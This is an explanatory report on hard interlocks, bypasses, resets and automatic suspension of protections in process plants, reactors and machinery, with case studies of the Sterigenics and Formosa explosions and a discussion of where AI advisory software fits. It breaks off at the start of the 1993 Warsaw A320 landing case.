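# Human override and safety interlocks in AI-assisted control of aircraft, industrial plants and medical devices

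## What is a hard interlock, and what does overriding it mean?

A hard interlock is protective logic that forces or blocks an action when a specified condition holds, and that ordinary control commands cannot overrule. Chemical plants, nuclear reactors, factory machines, aircraft and medical devices all contain such logic. For example, one interlock shuts off steam when the pressure in a vessel gets too high, and another cuts off a radiation beam when a door opens. Problems arise when someone wants to override an interlock because a sensor looks faulty or the process cannot be delayed. Engineers now also have to decide how much AI software may influence that decision, or whether it may make the decision itself. Overriding an interlock can mean several different things, which the example of a pressure vessel can illustrate.

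### Four layers on one vessel

Steam heats the vessel and pressurises it. An automatic controller, part of the basic process control system, measures the pressure and moves a steam valve to hold it at 10 bar (the pressures here are invented). If the pressure drifts up to 12 bar, an alarm sounds and an operator should find the cause and cut the steam. At 14 bar the interlock trips and closes a second valve, the shutdown valve, which drives the vessel towards its safe state, with no steam coming in. At 16 bar a spring-loaded relief valve opens and vents the vessel without any electronics.

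The sensor, logic and valve that carry out the interlock make up a safety instrumented system (SIS). *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) explains the term with almost the same drawing, which shows a pressure measurement, a programmable safety controller and a shutdown valve on one pressure vessel. The process industries' standard for these systems is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reproduces the 2003 first edition in full. The IEC replaced that edition in 2016 and renumbered some clauses, but the older text sets out the basic reasoning clearly. That text defines a protection layer as any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation.

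The vessel needs several layers of protection because each one sometimes fails. A layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it does not act when needed. A PFD of 0.005 means one failure in two hundred demands. A safety integrity level (SIL) is a band of PFDs; SIL 2, for instance, requires a PFD below 0.01. The British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), assumes that the operator who answers the alarm fails to take the correct action one time in ten. It accepts one in a hundred at best, and only where a plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. A table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives a relief valve a PFD of 0.01 for screening purposes.

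These figures combine by multiplication. Both HSE and the 2003 standard forbid a designer to assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, which is about once in eleven years. Round that to 0.1 per year and give the interlock a PFD of 0.005. The expected frequency of an overpressure that nothing stops is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.0000005 per year,

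or once in two million years. Take the interlock out and the result is once in ten thousand years. The 61508 Association's *The IEC61508 Operators' hymn sheet* (2017), a leaflet for plant staff from an industry group, puts the same point bluntly: if an assessment calls for a SIL 2 loop, then without that loop the risk is more than 100 times the company's own tolerable limit.

A PFD also rises between tests. A shutdown valve that sits open for years can seize without anyone noticing, and the chance of this grows with the interval between tests. According to the same leaflet, the SIL of an untested system eventually falls to zero.

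### Why the interlock has its own sensor, logic and valve

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the designer saved money by wiring the controller and the interlock to one pressure transmitter, and the transmitter sticks at 9 bar. The controller opens the steam valve to bring the reading up to 10. The real pressure climbs, but the reading stays at 9, so the interlock never trips. The same fault has caused the overpressure and disabled the interlock. For any failure that begins in that transmitter, the vessel is as exposed as if someone had bypassed the interlock.

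The 2003 standard therefore bars the control system and the interlock from sharing a device whose failure would both upset the control and require the interlock to act, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. The same reasoning applies to valves, because a steam valve that has jammed open cannot shut off the steam. HSE also cautions against assuming that a control valve can isolate a line properly. It calls identical control processors extremely vulnerable to common failures, since one fault can defeat every copy. Shared power and air supplies can fail too. The usual remedy is to have air pressure hold the shutdown valve open against a spring, so that the valve closes if air or signal is lost.

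HSE's guidance to its inspectors, which it uses to judge what a site should have in place, extends the requirement for independence to low-integrity safety functions. Industry practice has nevertheless loosened somewhat. According to The 61508 Association (2023), older safety systems typically had an air gap between them and the control system, but integrated systems are increasingly common, and a few designs now run control and safety functions in the same logic unit. Those designs rely on certified hardware and software for the separation that distance and separate cables used to provide, which makes it harder to tell from the wiring whether a given program can reach the interlock.

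### Five acts that people call "override"

The *Functional Safety Glossary*, from the industry website The Petro Solutions, puts bypass, override, defeat, disable, force, inhibit and muting under a single entry. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 also groups "overrides/inhibits/bypasses" in its list of what a designer must specify. An operator at the vessel who talks of overriding the protection could mean any of five acts, which differ greatly in how much of the protection they leave in place.

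| Act | What changes on the vessel | What still protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging the alarm | The horn stops; the steam keeps flowing | Controller, interlock, relief valve; the alarm only helps if the operator also acts |
| Resetting a latched trip | The shutdown valve may open again | All four layers, if the cause has gone |
| Bypassing the interlock | The shutdown valve no longer closes at 14 bar | Controller, alarm, manual shutdown, relief valve |
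| Changing the limit | The interlock trips at 15.5 bar instead of 14 | All four layers, with less margin and less time |
| Commanding the equipment directly | The operator, and no longer the controller, moves the steam valve | Alarm, interlock, relief valve |

Acknowledging an alarm can disable a layer of protection, even though it physically removes nothing and looks like the most harmless kind of override. *Layers of Protection* (2002), from AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), describes a case in which staff were moving material into a tank during a non-routine job. Somebody had earlier acknowledged a high-pressure alarm, the one layer that depended on a person's attention, because they assumed the instrument was faulty. The system meant to take the excess pressure was out of service, a plugged flame arrestor blocked the last vent, and the tank's roof ruptured.

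Trips need resetting because they latch, meaning they stay in force after their cause has gone. Without a latch, the shutdown valve would reopen as soon as the pressure fell below 14 bar, the pressure would climb again, and the vessel would cycle while people were still looking for the fault. Under the 2003 standard, once the SIS has brought the process to a safe state, it must keep it there until someone starts a reset, unless the safety specification directs otherwise. "Hard interlock" covers two functions that HSE names separately. In HSE's terms, a trip stops an excursion that has begun and should not reset itself without good justification. An interlock blocks an action that would start a hazard, such as opening a hatch on a vessel under pressure, and by nature releases when the condition clears.

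A reset clears a trip after the danger has ended and leaves the interlock ready to trip again, whereas a bypass stops the interlock from acting while the danger is present or could arise. The IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the second edition of the standard, defines a bypass broadly as any action or facility that prevents "all or parts of the SIS functionality" from running. Taking one of three sensors out of a vote for repair is therefore also a bypass, though a much smaller one than disabling the whole function.

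Changing the limit is easier to miss. An interlock set to trip at 15.5 bar still works, passes its tests and appears on no list of bypasses, but it trips only half a bar before the relief valve opens. If the limit is set at 17 bar, the relief valve always has to act first. Some changes are legitimate, since a batch plant may select different trip points for different recipes. HSE also warns that a "smart" transmitter can be accidentally re-ranged during maintenance, which shifts the real trip point without anyone touching the logic. The 61508 Association's leaflet requires a formal change procedure, and retraining of the operators, for any alteration to a safety loop.

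A direct command is an override in the strict sense because a person's command takes precedence over an automatic one. How much protection it removes depends on where it enters the system. If the operator switches the controller to manual and opens the steam valve from the screen, the interlock still closes the shutdown valve at 14 bar. But if he props the shutdown valve open or wires around it, he has bypassed the interlock.

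The right-hand column of the table also applies to only one act at a time. CCPS's *Safety is built in layers. Make sure they are in place* (2019) describes a 1999 accident at a plant that processed hot alumina slurry. The pressure control was in manual so that the operator could push the slurry through before it solidified. The high-pressure interlock was bypassed, and staff had disabled relief valves because the valves leaked after earlier openings. When part of the plant lost electrical power but kept its steam, the pressure rose unchecked until a vessel burst, injuring 29 people. CCPS attributes these conditions to a habit of bypassing safeguards to keep production going. Each step may have seemed tolerable to someone who assumed that the other layers were working.

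### Why removing protection needs stricter rules than adding it

Wrongly tripping the vessel usually loses some hours of production, but wrongly overriding the trip can kill people, so the 2003 standard makes shutting down the vessel easier than bypassing the interlock. It requires a manual means of shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that works the valves without going through the safety logic, unless the safety specification provides otherwise. Bypass switches need a key lock or a password, and the 2016 wording, as quoted by the consultancy Kenexis, adds "effective management controls". A bypass must also leave the alarms and the manual shutdown working.

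Let *S* be the loss from staying shut down, *H* the expected harm if someone lifts the trip while the danger is real, and *p* the probability that it is real. Lifting the trip does less expected damage only if *p* × *H* is less than *S*, so *p* must be below *S*/*H*. If the harm is a thousand times worse than the lost production, whoever lifts the trip must be more than 99.9% sure that it is spurious. HSE's best figure for an operator's response to an alarm is one failure in a hundred. That figure measures a different task, but it gives little reason to expect a quick judgement at a screen to be right 99.9% of the time.

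A working relief valve with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 cuts the expected harm a hundredfold, so 90% confidence would be enough to justify an override. This is the strongest argument for letting an experienced operator lift a trip, but it depends entirely on the operator knowing the state of the other layers. At the alumina plant, the relief valves could not be relied on.

Needless trips do harm beyond lost output. They teach people to distrust the interlock and bypass it, and they lead to restarts, which are non-routine operations. CCPS notes that plants often have fewer or weaker layers of protection in place during such operations. The 2003 standard has designers specify a maximum rate of spurious trips for reasons like these. The asymmetry is therefore only a strong default, and a designer who made the interlock trip on every doubtful reading would end up with one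 that is bypassed most of the time.

In some systems, stopping is itself dangerous. Closing a steam valve is what HSE calls a passive action, because nothing more needs to happen once the valve shuts. But a vessel containing a heat-producing reaction may need cooling water, stirring or an injected inhibitor to stay safe, and a trip that cut the power to all of these could start the runaway reaction it was meant to prevent. According to the 2003 standard, some safe states exist only while something keeps controlling the process. An aircraft in flight is the clearest example. Trips that are safe individually can also be dangerous together, as when several vessels vent into one flare system at once and overload it. For such equipment, the designer has to work out which action is protective before anyone can say which commands need the stricter rule.

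### Advisory, supervisory and protective components

Software near the vessel, AI or otherwise, falls into three classes by what it can physically do. An advisory component can only display recommendations on a screen. It may suggest that the 14 bar reading comes from a faulty transmitter, but it cannot move a valve or release a latch. HSE says expert systems, an older kind of AI, normally support the operator, and it treats their use for direct process control as novel.

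A supervisory component can act on the control system. On the vessel, it might lower the controller's target from 10 bar to 9, or transfer the steam valve from one controller to another. Myklebust and colleagues describe such a design, adapted from the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety. A supervisor, either a person or a program, compares the outputs of a trained AI function with a safe range and can switch to a simple backup, while separate limiting logic restricts what the AI's output can do. The supervisor doesn't need the power to hold the shutdown valve open in order to reduce the AI's freedom.

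The interlock is the protective component, and it closes the shutdown valve without anyone's consent. The 2003 standard excluded artificial intelligence from at least one type of protective component, general-purpose logic units that a plant wanted to use at SIL 2 based on their past record.

A program's class depends on how it can affect a safety function, not on its label in a drawing. If operators select bypasses in the ordinary control system and that system sends them to the SIS, a fault in the control system can disable the interlock. Under the 2003 standard, the control system is then reclassified as safety-related. The same reasoning applies to any adviser that can reach the bypass, even indirectly. Placing a person between the adviser and the bypass does not fully remove the adviser's influence. HSE counts an operator as part of the safety system when a safety function relies on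 the operator's action, and expects the hardware and software that support that action to have matching integrity. On that reading, a program that only displays information may still need assessment as safety equipment if the operator cannot judge the alarm without it.

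## Who may bypass or reset an interlock in a process plant?

Each plant's own bypass procedure determines who may bypass an interlock, because IEC 61511 does not assign that authority by job title. The quality of the procedure matters more than the rank of the person it names. The standard's scope statement, reproduced in the online standards catalogue GlobalSpec, places no direct requirements on the individual operator or maintenance person, and the duties fall on the company that runs the plant. The guidance to the 2003 edition, in the copy from the Bureau of Indian Standards, tells that company to define each role and give it unambiguous accountabilities. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* (Derbyshire, 2016) reports that the second edition also made a procedure for managing competence compulsory, with periodic assessments. Even for interlocks that reduce risk too little to earn a safety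 integrity level (SIL), HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low/undefined safety integrity* tells inspectors to look for competent staff and controlled access to software functions.

### Why operators need bypasses

Operators have good reasons to want a bypass, and the first is testing. To check the 14 bar trip on the steam-heated vessel, a technician has to feed the transmitter a pressure above 14 bar, which shuts off the steam unless someone has bypassed the interlock first. The interlock has to be tested because its probability of failure on demand (PFD) rises between tests.

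There is a best interval between tests, and a standard approximation finds it. Let *λ* be the rate of hidden dangerous failures, *T* the interval between tests and *t* the time the interlock spends in bypass during each test. The average chance of finding the interlock out of action is then roughly

*λT*/2 + *t*/*T*.

More frequent testing reduces the time an interlock spends with an undetected failure but increases the time it spends in bypass. With a failure rate of 0.004 per year and a four-hour test, the fraction of time the interlock is unavailable is about 0.0025 with yearly testing, 0.0019 with testing every six months, and 0.0056 with monthly testing. Monthly testing is worse than yearly testing here because the interlock spends so much time in bypass.

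Start-up is another reason to bypass an interlock. A pump may have an interlock that stops it when the discharge pressure is too low, but there is no discharge pressure until the pump runs, so it could never start with the interlock active. Many plants use logic to apply and remove this bypass. Spurious trips are harder to plan for. If the vessel's transmitter fails high, the interlock trips at a normal pressure, and until someone replaces the transmitter the plant must either stay shut down or run without that protection. Staying shut down is usually safer, though not for every process.

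### A bypass from request to record

Suppose the transmitter on the vessel has drifted, and a technician needs four hours to replace it while the process keeps running. The rules that apply begin at the design stage. Clause 10.3.2 of the 2016 edition lists what the safety specification must contain for each interlock, including how people reset it after a shutdown and written procedures for controlling and clearing any bypass. Clause 11.8 covers the facilities for testing and bypassing, and clause 16 covers operation and maintenance.

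The first step is a hazard review, because clause 16 allows the plant to keep running with a device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough. For the vessel, the reviewer has to ask what could raise the pressure in those four hours and whether the alarm and relief valve work. If the shift also plans a change of recipe, it may be sensible to wait.

Someone with the authority to refuse then has to approve the bypass, ideally not the person waiting for the equipment. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's accident report *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) describes the policy that three Formosa plants adopted after a fatal explosion at a fourth. The policy requires a manager's signature on a written permit, a list of alternative safeguards and a new evaluation every 24 hours.

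The approval should release a key or a password, which the technician needs to apply the bypass. A supervisor can take back a key at the end of the job, unlike a password that the technician has heard.

Compensating measures must be in place before anyone turns the bypass key. According to Derbyshire, the second edition explicitly required them in clause 11.8.5. For the vessel, the plant might lower the controller's target from 10 bar to 9 and station a second operator, with no other duties, at a separate gauge. That operator needs a pressure at which to act, say 12 bar, and a manual shutdown within reach. The gauge must not take its reading from the transmitter under repair. The operator must also have time to notice the rise and close the valve before the pressure climbs from 12 bar to a dangerous level.

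IEC 61511 requires the plant to alert operators, through an alarm or an operating procedure, when any part of the safety system is bypassed. A lamp or a message on the control-room display showing the bypass matters most at shift change, when the people who agreed to it leave.

Clause 11.8.4 also requires the plant to define the maximum time the system may stay in bypass for repair or testing while the process runs. For a four-hour job, the limit might be six hours. After that, the permit should lapse and someone should decide again whether to allow the bypass, based on the vessel's current state.

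To return the interlock to service, the technician has to show that it works. Derbyshire notes that the new edition requires a proof test after a repair, which many plants already did without a formal requirement. On the vessel, this means raising the test pressure past 14 bar and confirming that the interlock trips. Someone then removes the bypass, checks that the bypass indication has cleared and takes the key back.

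The last step is to record the bypass. The record should state the reason for it, who approved it, the compensating measures, and when it began and ended. The start and end times are needed to work out how much protection the plant has lost over a year. CCPS guidance, as summarised by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, calls for documentation and for communication to everyone affected.

### What bypassed hours cost

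The objective of clause 16, as ProcessOnline's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* quotes it, is to maintain the required SIL of each function during operation and maintenance. Hours in bypass count against that objective. A bypassed function fails every demand, so its PFD for those hours is 1. If *f* is the fraction of the year in bypass, the average is

PFD(average) = *f* × 1 + (1 − *f*) × PFD(normal).

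A function with a normal PFD of 0.002 is well within SIL 2. If it is bypassed for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours, its average PFD rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.002, or about 0.012. That is above the SIL 2 limit of 0.01, so the function now performs at SIL 1. To stay within SIL 2, it can be bypassed for no more than about 70 hours a year. A function with a normal PFD of 0.005 can be bypassed for only about 44 hours.

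Waiting for parts can use up that allowance quickly. Derbyshire warns that designers are often too optimistic when they claim a repair will take eight hours, and that a bypass can then stay on for a considerable time. One eight-hour repair a year would raise the average only from 0.002 to 0.003, but a two-week wait for a transmitter would raise it to 0.04. The second edition therefore requires plants to identify spare parts and keep them available.

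Compensating measures can recover much of the loss. If an operator at the gauge catches nine dangerous rises in ten, the combined average for the 88-hour case falls to about 0.003. But if the plant's risk assessment already takes credit for an operator who responds to the high-pressure alarm, having the same operator watch the gauge adds much less protection than calculated, because the plant cannot count the same person twice.

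The annual average can also mislead because it is accurate only if dangerous conditions arise evenly through the year. Bypasses cluster around start-ups and repairs, when upsets are more likely. If, as an illustration, a dangerous rise were ten times as likely during an hour in bypass as during any other hour, about 9% of dangerous rises would fall in the 1% of the year spent in bypass. The interlock would then miss roughly one in eleven instead of one in eighty-three. A plant that does most of its bypassing during start-up should not rely on the simple average.

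### Resetting and restarting after a trip

A reset needs less authority than a bypass because it leaves the interlock in force. An operator can usually do it, provided that the logic blocks a reset while the danger persists. On the vessel, pressing the reset button at 14.5 bar should have no effect. The pressure must first fall below the limit. A measured condition like this, which must hold before an action is allowed, is called a permissive. Under Clause 10.3.2, the designer specifies whether each function resets manually, semi-automatically or automatically, and includes restart procedures.

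A reset can still cause trouble if it also restarts the process. While the shutdown valve is closed, the vessel cools and its pressure falls below the controller's target. The controller responds by fully opening the steam control valve, but the shutdown valve blocks the steam. If the reset reopened the shutdown valve immediately, steam would rush in through the fully open control valve. The operator should therefore put the controller in a safe starting position first and then give a separate command to restart.

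Machine builders have turned this separation into a detailed rule in ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems. The rule covers cases such as a robot behind a light curtain. The robot stops when someone walks through the beam, but once that person is inside, nothing interrupts the beam, so an automatic reset could restart the robot with someone next to it. Where the risk assessment calls for a manual reset, the standard requires a separate device that a person operates deliberately. The control system may accept the reset only if all the safety functions and safeguards are working. The reset only allows the machine to accept a separate start command and must not start any motion itself.

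The reset button must also be outside the danger zone, where the person pressing it can see that nobody is inside. The 2015 edition also requires the system to accept the reset only when the person releases the button, so that a jammed or taped-down button cannot keep resetting the machine. These rules sensibly leave the logic to check the condition of the safeguards and the person to check what no sensor covers. The arrangement fails if the person presses the button without looking, and in both of the following accidents people acted on a wrong belief about what was inside a vessel.

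### Sterigenics: a password without a gas measurement

The Sterigenics plant in Ontario, California, sterilised medical products with ethylene oxide, a gas that can ignite at any concentration in air above 2.6%. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Sterigenics* (2006) describes the process. The plant filled a sealed chamber with about 40% ethylene oxide, removed about 60% of the gas in a first evacuation, and then removed the rest with repeated washes of nitrogen or air. Once the washes were finished, an operator opened the door about six inches, which automatically opened a vent at the back of the chamber. The vent led to an oxidizer, a pollution-control device with an open flame.

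The control computer ran this sequence. Operators could abort a cycle by pressing a button, and the computer would then pump out the gas and carry out the washes. Any other change to the sequence needed a manager's password.

On 19 August 2004 maintenance technicians checked chamber 7 for a gas injection fault, found none, and ran a final calibration cycle with 125 pounds of ethylene oxide and no products inside. They were keen to return the chamber to production, so they asked the maintenance supervisor if they could skip the gas washes. He agreed and gave one of them the password. A few minutes after entering it, the technician opened the door. Gas alarms sounded, but too late to shut down the oxidizer. The gas ignited in the oxidizer, and the flame travelled back through the duct and caused an explosion in the chamber. Flying glass injured four people in the control room. Nobody was in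 the sterilisation area, where three to seven people normally worked during a shift.

The supervisor and the technician believed that the first evacuation had removed all the gas. They thought the washes served only to clear gas from the products, so an empty chamber did not need them. Of the ten employees investigators interviewed about this, only managers and senior engineers knew that the washes were also essential in an empty chamber. A 1997 training session had included a warning that the evacuation left 40% of the gas behind, but the supervisor joined the company later, and the session had not distinguished between full and empty chambers.

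The interlocks could not correct the mistake. One relied on chamber pressure and another on a nitrogen-filled door gasket. Neither measured ethylene oxide, and a password could override both. A pressure sensor gives the same reading whether the chamber holds nitrogen or explosive gas at the same pressure. Investigators estimated that the concentration just before the explosion was 18%, several times the flammable limit, but nobody at the plant had a reading that would have shown this.

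Staff at Sterigenics followed the authorisation step, but the company had no hazard review by someone who understood the process and no measurement to test that person's judgement. Senior managers had assumed that the supervisor knew enough to use his password unsupervised. The original hazard study, from 1993, recorded "no effect" for the door opening with gas inside because it relied entirely on the automated controls to prevent harm, although a password could switch them off.

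Investigators from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended real-time concentration monitoring with alarms or interlocks, and proper training for everyone with a password. Monitoring is the more reliable remedy because it would still work when a trained person made a mistake. US safety bodies had recommended it to the industry, and Sterigenics had a microwave device that could monitor some of its chambers, though not chamber 7. Managers told the Board that no accurate and safe technology existed for a gas monitor that an earlier review had proposed, but the investigators found a suitable instrument for chambers on the market.

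### Formosa: an air hose on the wrong reactor

The Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, made PVC from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable gas that it handled as a liquid under pressure. Opening the bottom valve of a working reactor would empty the reactor into the building. An interlock guarded against this by measuring the right variable, reactor pressure, and holding the valve shut whenever it was above 10 psi (about 0.7 bar).

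Borden, the plant's previous owner, had installed the bypass for use in emergencies. If a reaction ran out of control, the emergency procedure told operators to connect the reactor to an empty one, which would relieve the pressure and help cool the contents. But the pressure in an emergency would be well above 10 psi, so the interlock would block the valve they needed. The bypass used quick-connect air hoses, so an operator could disconnect the valve from its controls and open it by attaching an emergency hose. The procedure required a supervisor's permission, but the supervisor did not have to be present, and nothing physically prevented anyone from using the hose.

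On the night of 23 April 2004, an operator was cleaning reactor D306 and next had to go down to the lower level to drain the cleaning water. He apparently went to D310 instead, which stood in the same position in the next group of four reactors and was in the middle of a batch at about 70 psi. When the bottom valve would not open, he attached the emergency hose to bypass the interlock without asking for permission, and the reactor emptied onto the floor. About 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped. Other workers, who did not know about the bypass, were trying to slow the release when the vinyl chloride exploded, killing five people, including the operator.

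The U.S. Chemical Safety Board could not ask the operator what he believed, but concluded that he probably thought he was at D306, with only water inside, and took the closed valve for a malfunction. The interlock was receiving a correct pressure signal that contradicted this, but he could not see it. The panel in front of him showed valve positions and the reactor's number, while the pressure and the state of the batch were displayed upstairs. The hose was close at hand, but to find out why the valve would not open, he would have had to climb the stairs, since operators did not normally carry radios.

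No physical barrier prevented the operator from bypassing the interlock. A 1992 hazard study had recommended that a supervisor witness every interlock bypass and that the hose system require a supervisor's key. The company did neither. A second study in 1999 concluded that the interlock, procedures and training were sufficient, even though a similar mistake had already occurred. When Formosa bought the plant in 2002, it abolished the positions of the group leaders who had been available to advise operators, leaving one shift supervisor for the whole site.

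The last warning came in February 2004, when another operator used the hose without permission and transferred the contents of a working reactor by mistake. Formosa retrained its operators and set a deadline of 1 April for a new bypass design. Staff met several times but could not agree on one, and the explosion happened three weeks after the deadline. The design problem may have been hard, since removing the hose would have disabled the emergency transfer. A supervisor's key would have kept the transfer possible but delayed it somewhat in an emergency.

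The investigators thought a proper analysis would probably have given this interlock no credit as an independent layer of protection, because its bypass was easy to use and poorly controlled, and left no trace. This is a harsher judgement than the bypass-time calculation can produce. If nobody knows how often a bypass is in use, *f* cannot be estimated, and the interlock's nominal PFD is a poor guide to the protection it provides.

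Both companies had also dismissed an earlier incident at a sister plant. In 1997 an operator at another plant of Sterigenics's predecessor opened the wrong chamber and caused an explosion, but officials thought this could not happen at Ontario because the chambers there were automated. In 2003 an operator at Formosa's Baton Rouge plant drained the wrong reactor, but managers at Illiopolis took no action because their plant had an interlock on that valve and Baton Rouge did not. Both companies treated the interlock as a reason not to examine how people might bypass it.

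The Baton Rouge plant responded by locking its drain valves and giving the keys only to supervisors. Formosa's plant in Delaware City went further and put two locks on each reactor's bottom valve. The cleaning operator held one key and the control-room operator held the other, so both had to agree to the operation. But only the cleaning operator had to look at the reactor, because the policy required the control-room operator to stay in the control room to keep it staffed. In May 2005 the control-room operator handed over the second key, and the cleaning operator went to a working reactor by mistake, opened both locks and transferred its contents, releasing about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride.

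## When may automatic logic suspend a protection by itself?

Automatic logic suspends protections in nuclear reactors, on factory machines and on aircraft, often without anyone signing off. Designers accept this where a few direct measurements show that the protection is unnecessary or that something else covers the hazard, and where the logic restores the protection when those measurements change. A permissive makes the suspension depend on a measurement, unlike the password at Sterigenics, which let a technician act on a belief about what was in the chamber. The measurement can still be a poor guide to the danger, as it was when an Airbus landed at Warsaw in 1993.

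### Reactor trips that stand in the way of start-up

A reactor trip drops the control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction. Some trips mainly protect the reactor during start-up, when wrongly withdrawing a group of rods or diluting the neutron-absorbing boron in the cooling water could raise the power faster than intended. Their limits are therefore low, typically 25% of full power. An operator or automatic logic must block these trips before the reactor can pass that limit and reach full power.

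IEEE 603, a standard for nuclear safety systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, calls such a suspension an operating bypass. Under Clause 6.6, the safety system must automatically prevent the bypass or start the safety function whenever the permissive conditions, those under which the bypass is allowed, do not hold. If the conditions lapse during a bypass, the system must remove the bypass, bring the plant back to a state where the conditions hold, or start the safety function. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made the 1991 edition binding by incorporating it by reference in 10 CFR 50.55a(h), according to its *Acceptance Criteria and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems Important to Safety*. The NRC's *Branch Technical Positions (ICSB)* took the same rule from the standard's predecessor, IEEE 279, which required a bypass to be removed automatically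 once its permissive conditions no longer held.

According to Control Engineering's *When should you bypass your safety system?*, process plants commonly bypass a well-designed safety function for a short time during start-up and rely on a team of operators, managers and specialists instead. That team has to remember to restore the function, whereas restoration under IEEE 603 does not depend on anyone's memory.

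### Blocking and restoring the 25% trip

Westinghouse's *AP1000 Design Control Document* describes how this works in one pressurised water reactor. Four separate sensors measure each variable, and the reactor trips when two of the four pass the limit. A permissive called P-10 shows whether the power is above about 10%. The NRC's *Potential for Loss of Reactor Trip Capability at Intermediate Power Levels* (1986) gives typical settings for Westinghouse reactors of the time, which show how one trip changes as power rises and falls.

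At 5% power the 25% trip is active, and the operator cannot block it. Each of the four measuring channels has a switch that changes state at 10%. Once two switches have changed, P-10 allows the operator to block the trip from the control room. If the operator forgets, the reactor trips at 25% and the start-up is lost. With the block in place, power can rise to 100%, and a separate trip at about 109% remains active throughout. When power falls, the 25% trip becomes active again without any human action once three of the four switches have reset below 10%.

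An operator can suspend this trip only when a permissive is present, but the logic restores it without an operator's command. The logic both suspends and restores other AP1000 trips without one.

| Trip | Below about 10% power | Above about 10% power |
|---|---|---|
| High neutron flux, source range (the most sensitive detectors) | Active until the operator blocks it, which a lower permissive must first allow | Logic blocks it |
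| High neutron flux, low setpoint | Active | Operator may block it |
| Low coolant flow | Logic blocks it | Active |
| Low coolant pressure | Logic blocks it | Active |
| High neutron flux, high setpoint | Active | Active |

At low power, automatic logic blocks the low-pressure trip so that staff can test the control rods while the plant is cold and depressurised. It also blocks the low-flow trip to avoid needless shutdowns.

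P-10 therefore has no safe way to fail. If it stays on after power has dropped, the start-up trips are unavailable when they are needed. If it indicates power below 10% when the reactor is at full power, the low-flow trip is lost.

Westinghouse reported a weakness of the first kind in 1986. The rules allowed a plant to run at power with one of the four channels out of service. If the switch on a second channel then stuck, only two switches could reset as power fell, and the logic needed three, so that one failure would leave the start-up trips blocked below 10% power. The NRC pointed out that a failed P-10 would also remove the source-range reading from the control room, so operators would lose one sign that power was rising. Westinghouse did not expect fuel to fail as a result, but thought that safety margins might shrink in a boron dilution or an uncontrolled rod withdrawal. It advised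 operators to check that P-10 had worked by watching its status lights whenever they reduced power below 10%. If they could not confirm this, the advice was to restore the missing trips with jumper wires or shut down.

Taking a channel out for repair is a maintenance bypass. When one channel is bypassed in the AP1000, the logic switches from two-out-of-four to two-out-of-three voting. One further failure would still leave two working channels, so one channel may stay in bypass indefinitely, whereas every hour in bypass mattered for the steam vessel's single transmitter. The design does not allow a second bypass.

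### How a light curtain lets a pallet through

Factories suspend protections far more often than reactors do. Suppose a robot stacks boxes inside a fenced cell, and a conveyor carries the full pallets out through an opening. A light curtain across the opening stops the robot if anyone walks in, but it would also stop the robot for every pallet. Machine builders therefore use muting, a brief automatic suspension of the protective function. IEC 62046, the international standard for applying equipment that detects people, covers how to set up muting.

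The muting sensors detect only the order and timing in which something blocks them, not whether it is a pallet. In an invented example, two sensors stand 0.3 m apart on the approach to the curtain, and the conveyor runs at 0.2 m per second. A pallet blocks the second sensor 1.5 seconds after the first, while a person walking at 1.6 m per second blocks it after about 0.2 seconds. If the logic mutes the curtain only when the second signal arrives between one and two seconds after the first, the pallet can pass without stopping the robot, but a person walking through at that speed still trips the curtain and stops it.

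A pallet 1.2 m long needs six seconds to cross the curtain. Muting should end as soon as the pallet has cleared the curtain, with a timer of perhaps ten seconds as a backup. If a pallet jams in the opening, the timer runs out, the curtain becomes active again and the robot stops. Somebody then has to clear the jam, usually from a position where they can see the opening, using a control that moves the conveyor only while they hold it down.

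Someone who walks at the conveyor's pace or rides on the pallet could satisfy the timing rule, so the layout has to guard against this, for instance by leaving too little room for a person beside the pallet. The machine-safety standard ISO 13849-1 requires other means to keep people safe during muting. Here the pallet provides much of that protection by filling the opening while the curtain is off.

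### What the accepted designs have in common

Both designs use a handful of direct measurements. P-10 depends on four switches and holds when at least two are on, which is the case in eleven of the sixteen possible combinations. An engineer can check all sixteen. The muting logic adds timing, but a short test programme can still cover early, late, missing and reversed signals.

The logic is also fixed. The operator chooses when to press the block button but cannot alter the 10% condition from the control desk, and the muting window does not adjust itself to the day's traffic. Engineers can therefore review each rule once and expect the same behaviour later. Such consistency is much harder to establish for a trained AI model.

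The suspending logic must be about as reliable as the protection it suspends. The formula for bypassed hours shows why, if *f* is instead the chance that the logic has wrongly suspended the protection when danger arises. A protection with a PFD of 0.002 stays within SIL 2 only if the logic wrongly suspends it in fewer than about one in 125 dangerous events. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* counts the hardware and software that prevent improper use of a less restrictive trip setting as part of the protection system. ISO 13849-1 similarly requires that muting not reduce the level of safety that the light curtain has to provide.

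In both cases the logic also restores the protection automatically, and restoring it needs at least as much care as suspending it. A failure to restore the protection can stay hidden until the next dangerous event, as might have happened with the stuck P-10 switch, whereas a failure to suspend it is obvious at once because the reactor or robot stops.

These conditions ensure that the logic follows its rule, but the rule may still suspend the protection at the wrong time, even when every sensor reads correctly.

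### Warsaw, 1993: the aircraft had landed, but the condition did not hold

On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt with 64 passengers and six crew, approached Warsaw as a weather front crossed the airport. An aircraft that had just landed reported windshear, a sudden change of wind along the flight path. The crew added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as their manual allowed. The wind was also shifting behind them, and at touchdown the tailwind was about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The tower did not have current wind data, and the crew did not act on the wind shown on their own displays.

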